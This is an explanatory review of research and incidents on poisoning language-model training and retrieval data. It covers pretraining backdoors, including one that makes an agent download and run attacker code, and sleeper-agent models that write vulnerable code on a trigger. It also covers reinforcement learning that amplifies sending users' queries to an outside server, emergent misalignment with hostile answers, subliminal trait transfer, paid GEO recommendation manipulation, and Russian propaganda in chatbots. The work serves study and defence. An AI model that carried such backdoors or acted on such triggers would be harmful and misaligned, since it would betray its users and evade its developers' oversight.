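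Newer work tends to find greater risk in larger models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines adapters, small add-ons that developers train instead of changing a whole model. A reliable backdoor took at least 23 poisoned examples in a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 15 or fewer in one of 7 billion, but this compares only two models using a single training set. The clearest evidence from pretraining is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), for which Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same amount of clean and poisoned text. Their most effective attack succeeded on 13.1 percent of prompts at 600 million parameters, 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. In the 2024 pretraining study, Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating backdoor but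 saw no clear pattern for the others. On balance, the evidence suggests that size does not protect a model and may well make it more vulnerable, but nobody has shown this for hidden triggers across the range of sizes that companies deploy.

### Does a backdoor survive later training?

A backdoor planted in pretraining matters to users only if it survives fine-tuning. The best-known evidence that backdoors can last is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two hidden behaviours, including writing vulnerable code when the prompt gave a later year. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that the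 code backdoor also stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues therefore question whether the result applies to an attacker who can only post text on the web. The result shows that a firmly planted backdoor can be hard to remove, but not that a few web pages could plant one that firmly.

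Tests that began with smaller amounts of poison gave mixed results. Ordinary safety training removed the harmful-requests backdoor of 2024, although the researchers suspected that their models, which had limited pretraining, were too weak to learn it properly. In a small test, Souly and colleagues trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples cut attack success to below 30 percent, and in Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. This is encouraging, but the training taught the models the reverse of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may not have the right examples.

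Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test, which combined a harmful behaviour, poison only in the pretraining data, and a full course of clean training afterwards. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to download a program from the attacker's server and run it on the user's machine. The clean training had three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

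The backdoor survived all three stages. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the success rate was 92.0 percent after the first stage and 92.7 percent after the last when the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on a target's computer. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in front of the agent, the final rate was only 10.5 percent. These rates count a prompt as a success if the model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so a single attempt would succeed less often. On ordinary command-line requests without the trigger, the poisoned models never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

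Later training can also strengthen a backdoor. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used fine-tuning to plant a faint tendency to send users' questions to an outside server. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 did this at most 0.2 percent of the time. Afterwards they did it for 40 to 98 percent of inputs like those in training and 13 to 30 percent of unfamiliar ones. The reinforcement learning data was clean, but the server returned correct answers, so consulting it earned the models higher rewards and training reinforced the behavior. The same procedure did not amplify a weaker tendency, planted by poisoning 2 percent of the fine-tuning data. The attack also requires that the developer let models reach the internet during training.

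Most of these results fit the explanation that a backdoor lasts unless later training covers the planted behaviour, though none of the studies tested this directly. Safety training covers harmful requests, and the harmful-requests backdoor disappeared. It barely deals with gibberish after a strange string or with a particular file path, and those backdoors remained. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting what it learned from the poisoned data. If this explanation is right, having gone through safety training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

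### Can 250 documents poison any model?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* reports Souly and colleagues' result carefully, saying that 250 documents could poison "every model we tested". This is narrower than the claim that 250 documents can poison any model, to which the result is easily shortened. The announcement also mentions backdoors that leak sensitive data, which are part of the wider danger but not of the experiment.

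The planted behaviour was gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, and harmful behaviour may need more poison. Hu and colleagues repeated their attack on the 4-billion-parameter model with 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the headline claim but only 0.0005 percent of the data. After all the later training, the model issued the attacker's command on 1.4 percent of prompts, again counting the best of 32 attempts. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison did slightly worse, at 0.8 percent, so chance clearly played a part. They also tried these low rates only with the rare string, so it is unknown how the far more effective file-path trigger would do with 2,500 documents.

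Hu and colleagues' study also cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage. All of its models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number and the percentage rose and fell together, as they had in 2024. The idea that a fixed number of documents can plant harmful behaviour in pretraining is still an extrapolation from experiments on gibberish and language switching.

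Souly and colleagues also tested only up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, well short of the largest models. Olmo 3's pretraining mix, at about 6 trillion tokens, is 23 times larger, so applying their result to it assumes that the pattern holds over another increase as great as the one they tested. It may hold, since their data show no sign of a limit. They note that they did not assess whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and they do not claim to have demonstrated a complete attack.

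The researchers also put the poison straight into the training data, so it did not have to get past a filter. Zhang, Rando and colleagues expect that a filter based on perplexity might catch gibberish but that other kinds of poison would probably get through. A comment on a web page is also usually far shorter than the average document here, which has 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 documents with one short planted comment each would produce a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) combines published attacks into longer scenarios without assuming that success rates carry over from one experiment to another. The same caution is sensible when combining the figure of 250 with the estimate by Graf and colleagues of how many planted comments reach a corpus.

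Even if a harmful backdoor in a model trained on 6 trillion tokens took a hundred times as many documents, 25,000 of the same length, they would make up only 0.0007 percent of the data. A developer who estimates the risk from the share of the corpus an attacker could control would probably dismiss an amount that small, and the evidence from these backdoors suggests that would be a mistake.

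## Can poisoned text change what a model tells every user?

In experiments, poisoned text has changed what models tell every user about facts and politics and, when used in fine-tuning, about almost anything. Poison that works without a trigger is easier to discover than a backdoor, but the attacker doesn't have to get a trigger into anyone's prompt, and the poisoned text can look like ordinary web pages.

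In 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried four attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent. One had no trigger and was meant to make models favour one product over another, or a false answer over a true one. Its effect was still measurable after fine-tuning on clean data. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, however, clean fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference for one company. Later training may therefore weaken such a slant, but a developer cannot count on training to remove it.

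### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Most of these studies measure which answer the model prefers when asked about the planted claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) also examined what happens when something else depends on that answer. They further trained eight open models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on text containing statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control models on the same text with the true capitals. After 1,000 false statements per country, the poisoned models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct tests.

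The researchers then used the models in a guessing game. A simple program has eight city cards and asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether a country's capital is among four of the cities. It then picks the card that best fits the answers. The program's rule is fixed, so its pick can change only if the model's answers change. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with the controls.

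Part of the gap comes from the game's design, since the questions overlap enough for the program to correct one wrong answer. The planted fact also had a weaker effect on individual answers. The smallest poisoned model leaned toward the false side on 42.4 percent of boards when asked a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, compared with 27 to 29 percent for clean models.

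A model could also pass a direct test and still be affected. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 combinations of country and training run. Those combinations accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model's pick changed from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in the other model. Similarly, a chatbot might correctly warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin when a tester asks but mishandle the combination when it drafts a care plan, though this is an extrapolation from a game about capitals.

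Tian and Rizoiu repeated the exercise with real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on these posts and gave it twelve open-ended prompts, ten of which did not mention arson. Over three training runs, 15 of 36 answers included claims of arson arrests. Such claims appeared in one answer from models trained on neutral text and three from models trained on corrected posts. Seven of nine requests for a public briefing produced the claim.

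The model could repeat the story without the number 183. In a further test, the misleading wording about arrests produced the same claim even when the training text gave the correct figure of 24. A fact-checker who compared only the numbers would have found nothing wrong. The effect varied between runs, from 2 to 8 answers out of 12, and the posts made up 1.76 percent of the training text, far more than an attacker could expect to place in a web-scale corpus.

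### Vaccine misinformation in the Pile

Alber and colleagues corrupted much smaller shares of their dataset, The Pile, which combines web text with curated collections such as PubMed's biomedical papers. They used a language model to write 150,000 medical articles containing misinformation, which took 24 hours according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. They replaced a small part of the training data with some of this text and trained models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch. Clinicians then judged the models' output for harm without knowing which models were corrupted.

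In the best-known result, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with misinformation about vaccines. The resulting models produced 4.8 percent more harmful content. The attack used 2,000 articles, which cost about $5 to generate. The technology site TechSpot reports that the corrupted models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the planted articles had not covered.

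Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Meta's LLaMA 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They reached this figure by holding the percentage constant. If false claims behave like the backdoors in the study by Souly and colleagues, the true number could be far lower. Nobody has run that test for medical misinformation. (A summary by the researchers' hospital, NYU Langone, gives the impression that they injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 themselves. They did not.)

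Medical benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, few of which touch the targeted claim, which helps explain why the corrupted models' scores didn't change. Tian and Rizoiu found much the same on a general test of 14,042 questions. Their model scored 0.31 percentage points lower after training on false capitals than after training on true ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both versions scored about four points below the original model, so without the version trained on true capitals as a control, the researchers might have blamed the false facts for a loss caused by the extra training.

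A small rise in harmful answers is also hard to notice because ordinary models already make many medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin et al., 2025) describes a comparison on real patients' medication lists in which established software found 280 clinically relevant drug interactions and GPT-4 found 80. A hospital that noticed its chatbot had missed the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin would have little reason to suspect sabotage.

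Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as "this drug treats that disease". Software picks out the medical terms in an answer, turns each statement into a pair of terms with a relationship between them, and looks for a match in the graph. If it finds none, it flags the answer. The method works with any model and, according to NYU Langone, runs on consumer hardware in nearly real time.

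The screen caught 91.9 percent of harmful content, a measure called recall. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged passages that really are harmful), was 85.7 percent. Precision follows from those two numbers:

precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

About one in five of the screen's flags was therefore a false alarm, and about one harmful passage in twelve got through. These error rates might be acceptable if a pharmacist reviews the flags, but would be awkward in a chatbot that blocks answers automatically. The screen also depends on the graph being complete and current, since a correct new finding has no match until it is added. The screen leaves the false information in the model, where it could still influence an answer that contains no checkable statement, such as one that fails to mention a risk.

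### Where the Chinese ministry's figures come from

In August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security warned that false text amounting to 0.01 percent of training data can increase harmful output by 11.2 percent. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025), a China Daily report, says the ministry cited only "research". Two days later, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2025) printed the same figure and a second one, a rise of 7.2 percent when 0.001 percent of the text is false, also without naming a study.

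The figures very probably come from a study by Alber and colleagues. The lower poisoning rate matches their headline result, and TechSpot's account of the study includes a number close to the ministry's. But the published versions differ on what that number measures.

| Poisoned share | Figure | Given as | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 11.2% | Increase in harmful output | Zou, Science and Technology Daily |
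| 0.001% | 7.2% | Increase in harmful output | Science and Technology Daily |
| 0.001% | "over 7 percent" | Share of answers with incorrect information | TechSpot |
| 0.001% | 4.8% | Increase in harmful content | Alber and colleagues, as quoted by Futurism |

An increase of 7 percent is different from a total of 7 percent, and the size of an increase depends on whether it is relative or in percentage points. If 20 answers in 100 were harmful before, a relative increase of 7.2 percent would bring the number to between 21 and 22, while an increase of 7.2 percentage points would bring it to about 27. The 4.8 percent figure comes from training on 100 billion tokens. The larger figures may come from smaller models that the team trained on less data.

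Whichever reading is correct, the ministry's wording is much broader than the experiment. Alber and colleagues inserted deliberately harmful articles on chosen medical topics and measured harm in medical answers, not the effect of "false text" in general. Any corpus taken from the web surely contains more than 0.01 percent false text already, including the corpus behind their clean models, so the result cannot mean that every 0.01 percent of false text adds 11.2 percent more harm. The result also doesn't show how a commercial chatbot would respond, because such a chatbot has far more than 4 billion parameters, its developer filters and fine-tunes it in ways the study did not reproduce, and most of its answers are unrelated to medicine.

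The result does show that a tiny amount of concentrated misinformation can measurably affect a model's output on the subject it addresses. Smaller datasets are easier to poison. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes how poisoned fine-tuning data changed the advice that GPT and Llama models gave on vaccines and drugs, though an attacker would first need to be able to alter that data.

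### State media in the training data

Political text can shift a model's answers even when there is no sign that its writers had models in mind. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of this effect, most of them about China. It uses "state-coordinated media" to mean material that the Chinese state scripts or curates, including articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

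They first looked for this material in CulturaX, a public multilingual training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, by searching for shared five-word sequences. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the dataset, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24 percent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. That figure matters more here because a model presumably learns how to write about China's leaders mostly from text that mentions them. Since the method compares wording rather than web addresses, it should also catch copies on other sites that a blocklist of state outlets would miss.

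Unlike CulturaX, the training data of most commercial models is not public, so the researchers tested these models by giving them the first half of phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media. The models completed the phrases correctly 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. This is fairly good evidence that the phrases were in the models' training data, though it doesn't show how much of the material was.

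Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by further pretraining Llama-2-13b on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of the model's answers to political prompts in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. With no effect, the figure would be about 50 percent. The shift carried over to prompts in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems, which share tokens with Chinese.

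This experiment shows that the material can cause a shift, but it is weaker evidence of how large the shift would be in practice. The model was trained on a concentrated dose of the documents after its main pretraining, whereas in a commercial model's training data they would be scattered among trillions of tokens. The experiment also used Llama 2, which dates from 2023.

The researchers then compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. If state-coordinated text had influenced the models, their answers about China's leaders and institutions should be more favourable in Chinese, where that text is common. Nine annotators compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each had come from, and rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3 percent of pairs. The difference also appeared with real users' questions and in prompts about Russia and North Korea.

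The last study covered 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly in that country. In countries with less press freedom, models wrote more favourably about the government in the country's own language than in English. In countries with a very free press, the language made little difference. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. They did the detailed work on China to examine the mechanism directly.

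Even there, scripted articles may be only part of the cause. Censorship also discourages private citizens from publishing criticism, which makes the rest of the web in that language more favourable to the government. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, makes this argument about Russian. Russian-language pages on some topics are likely to reflect a single state-endorsed viewpoint, it argues, because the law suppresses the alternatives. A developer who removed every state outlet from such a corpus would still be training on text skewed by censorship.

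The influence may be stronger in languages with little text online, where a model has few other sources to balance state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and finds that state media supplies up to 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur.

None of this proves data poisoning as Hershkovitz defines it, which requires an attempt to subvert what a model learns. The Publicity Department intends to persuade, but its scripts are for newspaper readers, and China's government coordinated its press long before anyone trained a chatbot on it. Waight and colleagues suspect that the pattern results from how developers train models, and they see no direct effort at manipulation in it. In a passage quoted in Hendrix's *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (2026), they warn that states "might strategically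 exploit" this route now that its effect is known. They also point out that a chatbot separates a claim from its source, so its users don't see who published the claim and can't allow for that, as readers of a party newspaper can.

Intent makes little difference to what the text does to the model, but it affects which remedies make sense. Checks for tampering would find nothing, because the outlets really published this text. TildeOpen's developers treat propaganda as a problem of content and filter Russian-language data by topic. They cite censorship inside Russia and a coordinated network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites (discussed in the next section). To build such a filter, someone has to decide which governments' views count as propaganda, and a regulator in Beijing would presumably keep much of what a developer in Latvia removes.

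### When a narrow dataset changes a model's character

In the examples so far, a model learned roughly what the poisoned text stated. Fine-tuning can have much wider effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

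In the most useful control for judging datasets, the examples contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a computer security class. The broad effect did not appear. A reviewer who checked only the code would rate the two datasets as equally bad, though only the original changed the model's behaviour in general. A plausible explanation is that training on the original dataset makes a model more likely to act like an assistant who would secretly harm its user, and that this carries over to other subjects.

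In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with other datasets, including bad medical advice, and in much smaller models, one with only half a billion parameters. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. Researchers at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the change, though a developer would have to notice it first.

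Insecure code and bad medical advice are visibly bad, but a model can also learn harmful behavior from examples that look harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each fact matched Adolf Hitler's biography, but none identified him. The model took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects. A reviewer reading the examples one at a time would have had no reason to reject any, although one reading them together might have seen the pattern.

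These experiments all used fine-tuning on datasets made largely of the unusual material, so they do not show that a few such pages in a pretraining corpus would have the same effect. They are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on a dataset downloaded from an unknown source.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Reading all the examples together may not help either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and then had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before the training and more than 60 percent afterwards. Fine-tuning a copy on numbers from a misaligned model likewise made some of the copy's answers misaligned, even after the researchers had removed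 numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

The lists contain no message about owls that a person could decode. The effect depends on the two models starting from the same parameters, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the first model, called the teacher, has moved from that starting point by a small change Δ in its parameters. Let *J* stand for how strongly each parameter affects the output on the training examples, so that the teacher's output differs from the original by about *J*Δ. A copy that trains to reduce the squared difference takes a step in the direction *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ. To see whether this step leads towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

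Δ<sup>T</sup>*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

The result can never be negative, so a small enough step never moves the copy further from the teacher, whatever the examples are about. By imitating the teacher's numbers, the copy also picks up some of the change that made the teacher like owls. If the copy starts from different parameters, its *J* is different and the argument no longer holds. This mostly matches the experiments, in which the trait generally did not pass between models built on different bases.

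That seemed to limit the danger, as did the finding in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed the effect. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., 2026) adapted the method into a poisoning attack that worked across different models and still worked when another model paraphrased every example.

An attacker who used this method would still need a developer to train on text written by the attacker's model. Developers train on a great deal of model-written text, including datasets published by others, and such a dataset can carry the trait even if every line passes a content filter. With a provenance record of which model wrote the text and any fine-tuning that model had, the developer would at least know where to look. Testing the finished model's behaviour may reveal more, but only if the testers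 think to ask about the trait.

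## Has poisoning happened outside the laboratory?

People have planted text to influence commercial chatbots, and some have succeeded. When someone measured an effect, though, the text probably reached the chatbot through live web search, which is retrieval poisoning rather than training-data poisoning. Researchers have found propaganda and machine-generated nonsense in archives that developers train on, but nobody has publicly shown that a deliberate campaign changed a deployed model through its training data.

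### Paid recommendations in China

On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) used its annual consumer-rights programme to expose the sale of chatbot recommendations. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), CCTV had an industry insider make up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The insider promoted it with the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program openly on sale on a Chinese shopping site, which produced reviews by fictional customers and experts. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that more than a dozen articles were enough to get the wristband recommended. Within hours, two mainstream AI models were recommending it to people who asked about wearable devices, and three days later several platforms were doing so.

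That speed makes training a very unlikely explanation. Developers take weeks or months to train and release a model, whereas a chatbot with web search can use an article as soon as a search engine lists it. Cheng therefore describes the scheme as manipulating what AI systems retrieve. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose AI-generated summary, *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), instead attributes the recommendations to poisoned training data. Alibaba said such techniques did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. This statement fits the retrieval explanation better, and it could be true even if Qwen had recommended the wristband. ByteDance said the techniques did not affect its chatbot Doubao.

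Three-month subscriptions to GEO services cost from 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider claimed to CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. Beijing Youth Daily's follow-up, *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), explains how providers prove delivery. They ask the chatbots a set of questions before the campaign, when the client's brand does not appear, and again afterwards, when it does. A provider paid on that basis has no reason to care whether future models are trained on its text.

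Many of the clients are lesser-known brands and makers of health products, which have high margins and loose industry standards. In one case, a little-known liquor brand published articles ranking itself above Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous liquors, and then appeared in several chatbots' top-ten lists. Nobody seems to have measured the harm to buyers properly. *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, from the trade newsletter datayuan (2026), reports that complaints about products and services that AI falsely recommended rose 47 percent, and that 80 percent of them were linked to GEO, but it gives no source.

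The Ministry of State Security published its own account of the trade on 21 April 2026. The account, as summarised in *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!* (Wang, 2026), describes a division of labour between people who develop the software, generate the content, register accounts, post in bulk and manipulate rankings. The ministry warned that parts of this chain cross borders and that hostile foreign forces could use it to spread political rumours. It also said that models collect the planted text during both training and retrieval, and that a little false content can become a "standard answer" through repeated learning. It gave no example of this happening in training and no measurement of the effect. It also warned about backdoors planted through fine-tuning or plug-ins, again without examples or measurements.

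Press coverage of the warning also exaggerated the laboratory evidence. A security expert quoted in Guo's *国际合作必不可少,普通用户也有贡献,治理AI“投毒”需结合多方力量* said that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a model with 130 billion parameters, ten times the size of the largest model that Souly and colleagues tested. China Media Project also sees a political purpose in the campaign, arguing that officials are treating a real consumer problem as part of an older story about ideological contamination that only the state can cure.

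Retrieval poisoning could later become data poisoning, because promotional articles stay online and can be collected in the next crawl. Lian Yunbo, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, warned in Beijing Youth Daily of "synthetic consensus", in which later models retrieve, cite and train on generated text until copies of one source look like agreement among many. This is plausible, but Lian described it as a future danger and gave no example. Three months after the broadcast, and despite an enforcement campaign, the newspaper found that the publicity had made the trade in such text better known. Sellers continued it under more respectable names, such as "source management".

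### The Pravda network

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, the group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that *TildeOpen LLM* reports removing from its training data. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024. The sites mostly repeat stories from Russian state media and Telegram channels, and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers suspect that the sites are aimed more at AI systems than at people, a tactic that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, calls LLM grooming.

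There is some direct evidence of intent, though not from the network's own operators. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the firm planned sites resembling Wikipedia to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three such sites for Armenia went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents are good evidence of what the firm wanted, but they provide little evidence about whether chatbots changed.

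NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the figure that made the Pravda network famous. Its report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the test used 15 false narratives, and seven of the chatbots cited specific Pravda articles as sources. NewsGuard's summary refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", but Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data instead. NewsGuard's test could not have shown that the claims came from training data. The network also mostly republishes other outlets' stories, so a chatbot could have picked up some of the claims elsewhere.

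In October 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. They then put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 percent) referred to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

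Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Of the 34 references, 14 came in answers to NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 in answers to prompts the researchers matched to details found only in Pravda stories. They argue that if grooming had worked, the references should have appeared across all kinds of questions. A separate study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, supports the data-void explanation, according to the analysis site Riddle.

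The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. An event that never happened has no honest coverage, so anyone who invents one also creates a data void. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create voids artificially. The CCTV test worked similarly, because there were no genuine reviews of the Apollo-9 to compete with the fake ones. Thirteen prompts are too few to estimate how often ordinary users would encounter such claims.

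### What the 2026 tests found

Later tests for Russian propaganda in chatbots gave results ranging from under 10 percent to about 70 percent. Most of the difference probably comes from which questions the researchers asked and what they counted.

The largest test, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine, then put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 percent of answers to questions about Kremlin narratives matched such a narrative, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it.

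Demos, a British think tank, studied a different operation, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the researchers took 50 claims from the group's articles and asked five models about them in three languages. In 16.6 percent of answers, the model endorsed the group's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI objected that its model in the test was a retired one, available only to developers and not in ChatGPT.

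Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately concentrates on the hardest subjects. Its questions concern claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover, such as Russia's supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70 percent of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71 percent. But these figures include answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral in 48 percent, so the shares of all answers were about

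0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20 for Claude, and 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 0.34 for Mistral.

| Test | Questions about | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false narratives spread by Pravda sites | Repeating the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, most of them very specific | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| Nilsson-Julien, on Demos | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Endorsing the claim, repeating it uncritically or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
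| Global Disinformation Index | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | 70–71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and Ukraine news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question about the war is therefore unlikely to get propaganda in reply, but the risk is much higher if they ask about an obscure claim that only propagandists have written about.

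Blocking known sites may not remove that risk. When the Global Disinformation Index researchers gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in its search results for one of 34 answers, compared with 30 without the list. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13). The sample is too small to establish much, but the same claims may have reached Claude through sites not on the list.

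### Did Pravda articles enter training data?

Tests of chatbots with live search cannot show what their models learned in training. So for *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched Common Crawl. It found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a full list of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

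Pages in the archive must still pass developers' filters before a model is trained on them. If filters kept these pages at the overall rate for Olmo 3's web data, about one in eighty, roughly 500 would remain. The true number could well be lower, because the network copies so much from elsewhere and developers remove duplicates. Olmo 3's training data probably contains few of these pages, since its web data stops at the end of 2024. The 250-document result, which DFRLab cites as a reason for alarm, came from documents that taught models to react to a trigger, and propaganda articles have no trigger. Nobody has tested how many of Pravda's articles it would take to change a model's answers about the war.

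To check whether a model had learned such material, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening of an article and let it continue. The method works best on a model without chat training, and few large ones are public. This one's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so the researchers could not test for them. They tried older material instead:

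- **An RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine.** Common Crawl had stored this piece from the Russian state broadcaster at least 17 times in 2023, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.
- **Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger.** Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of its pages, but the model reproduced none of the text that the researchers tried.
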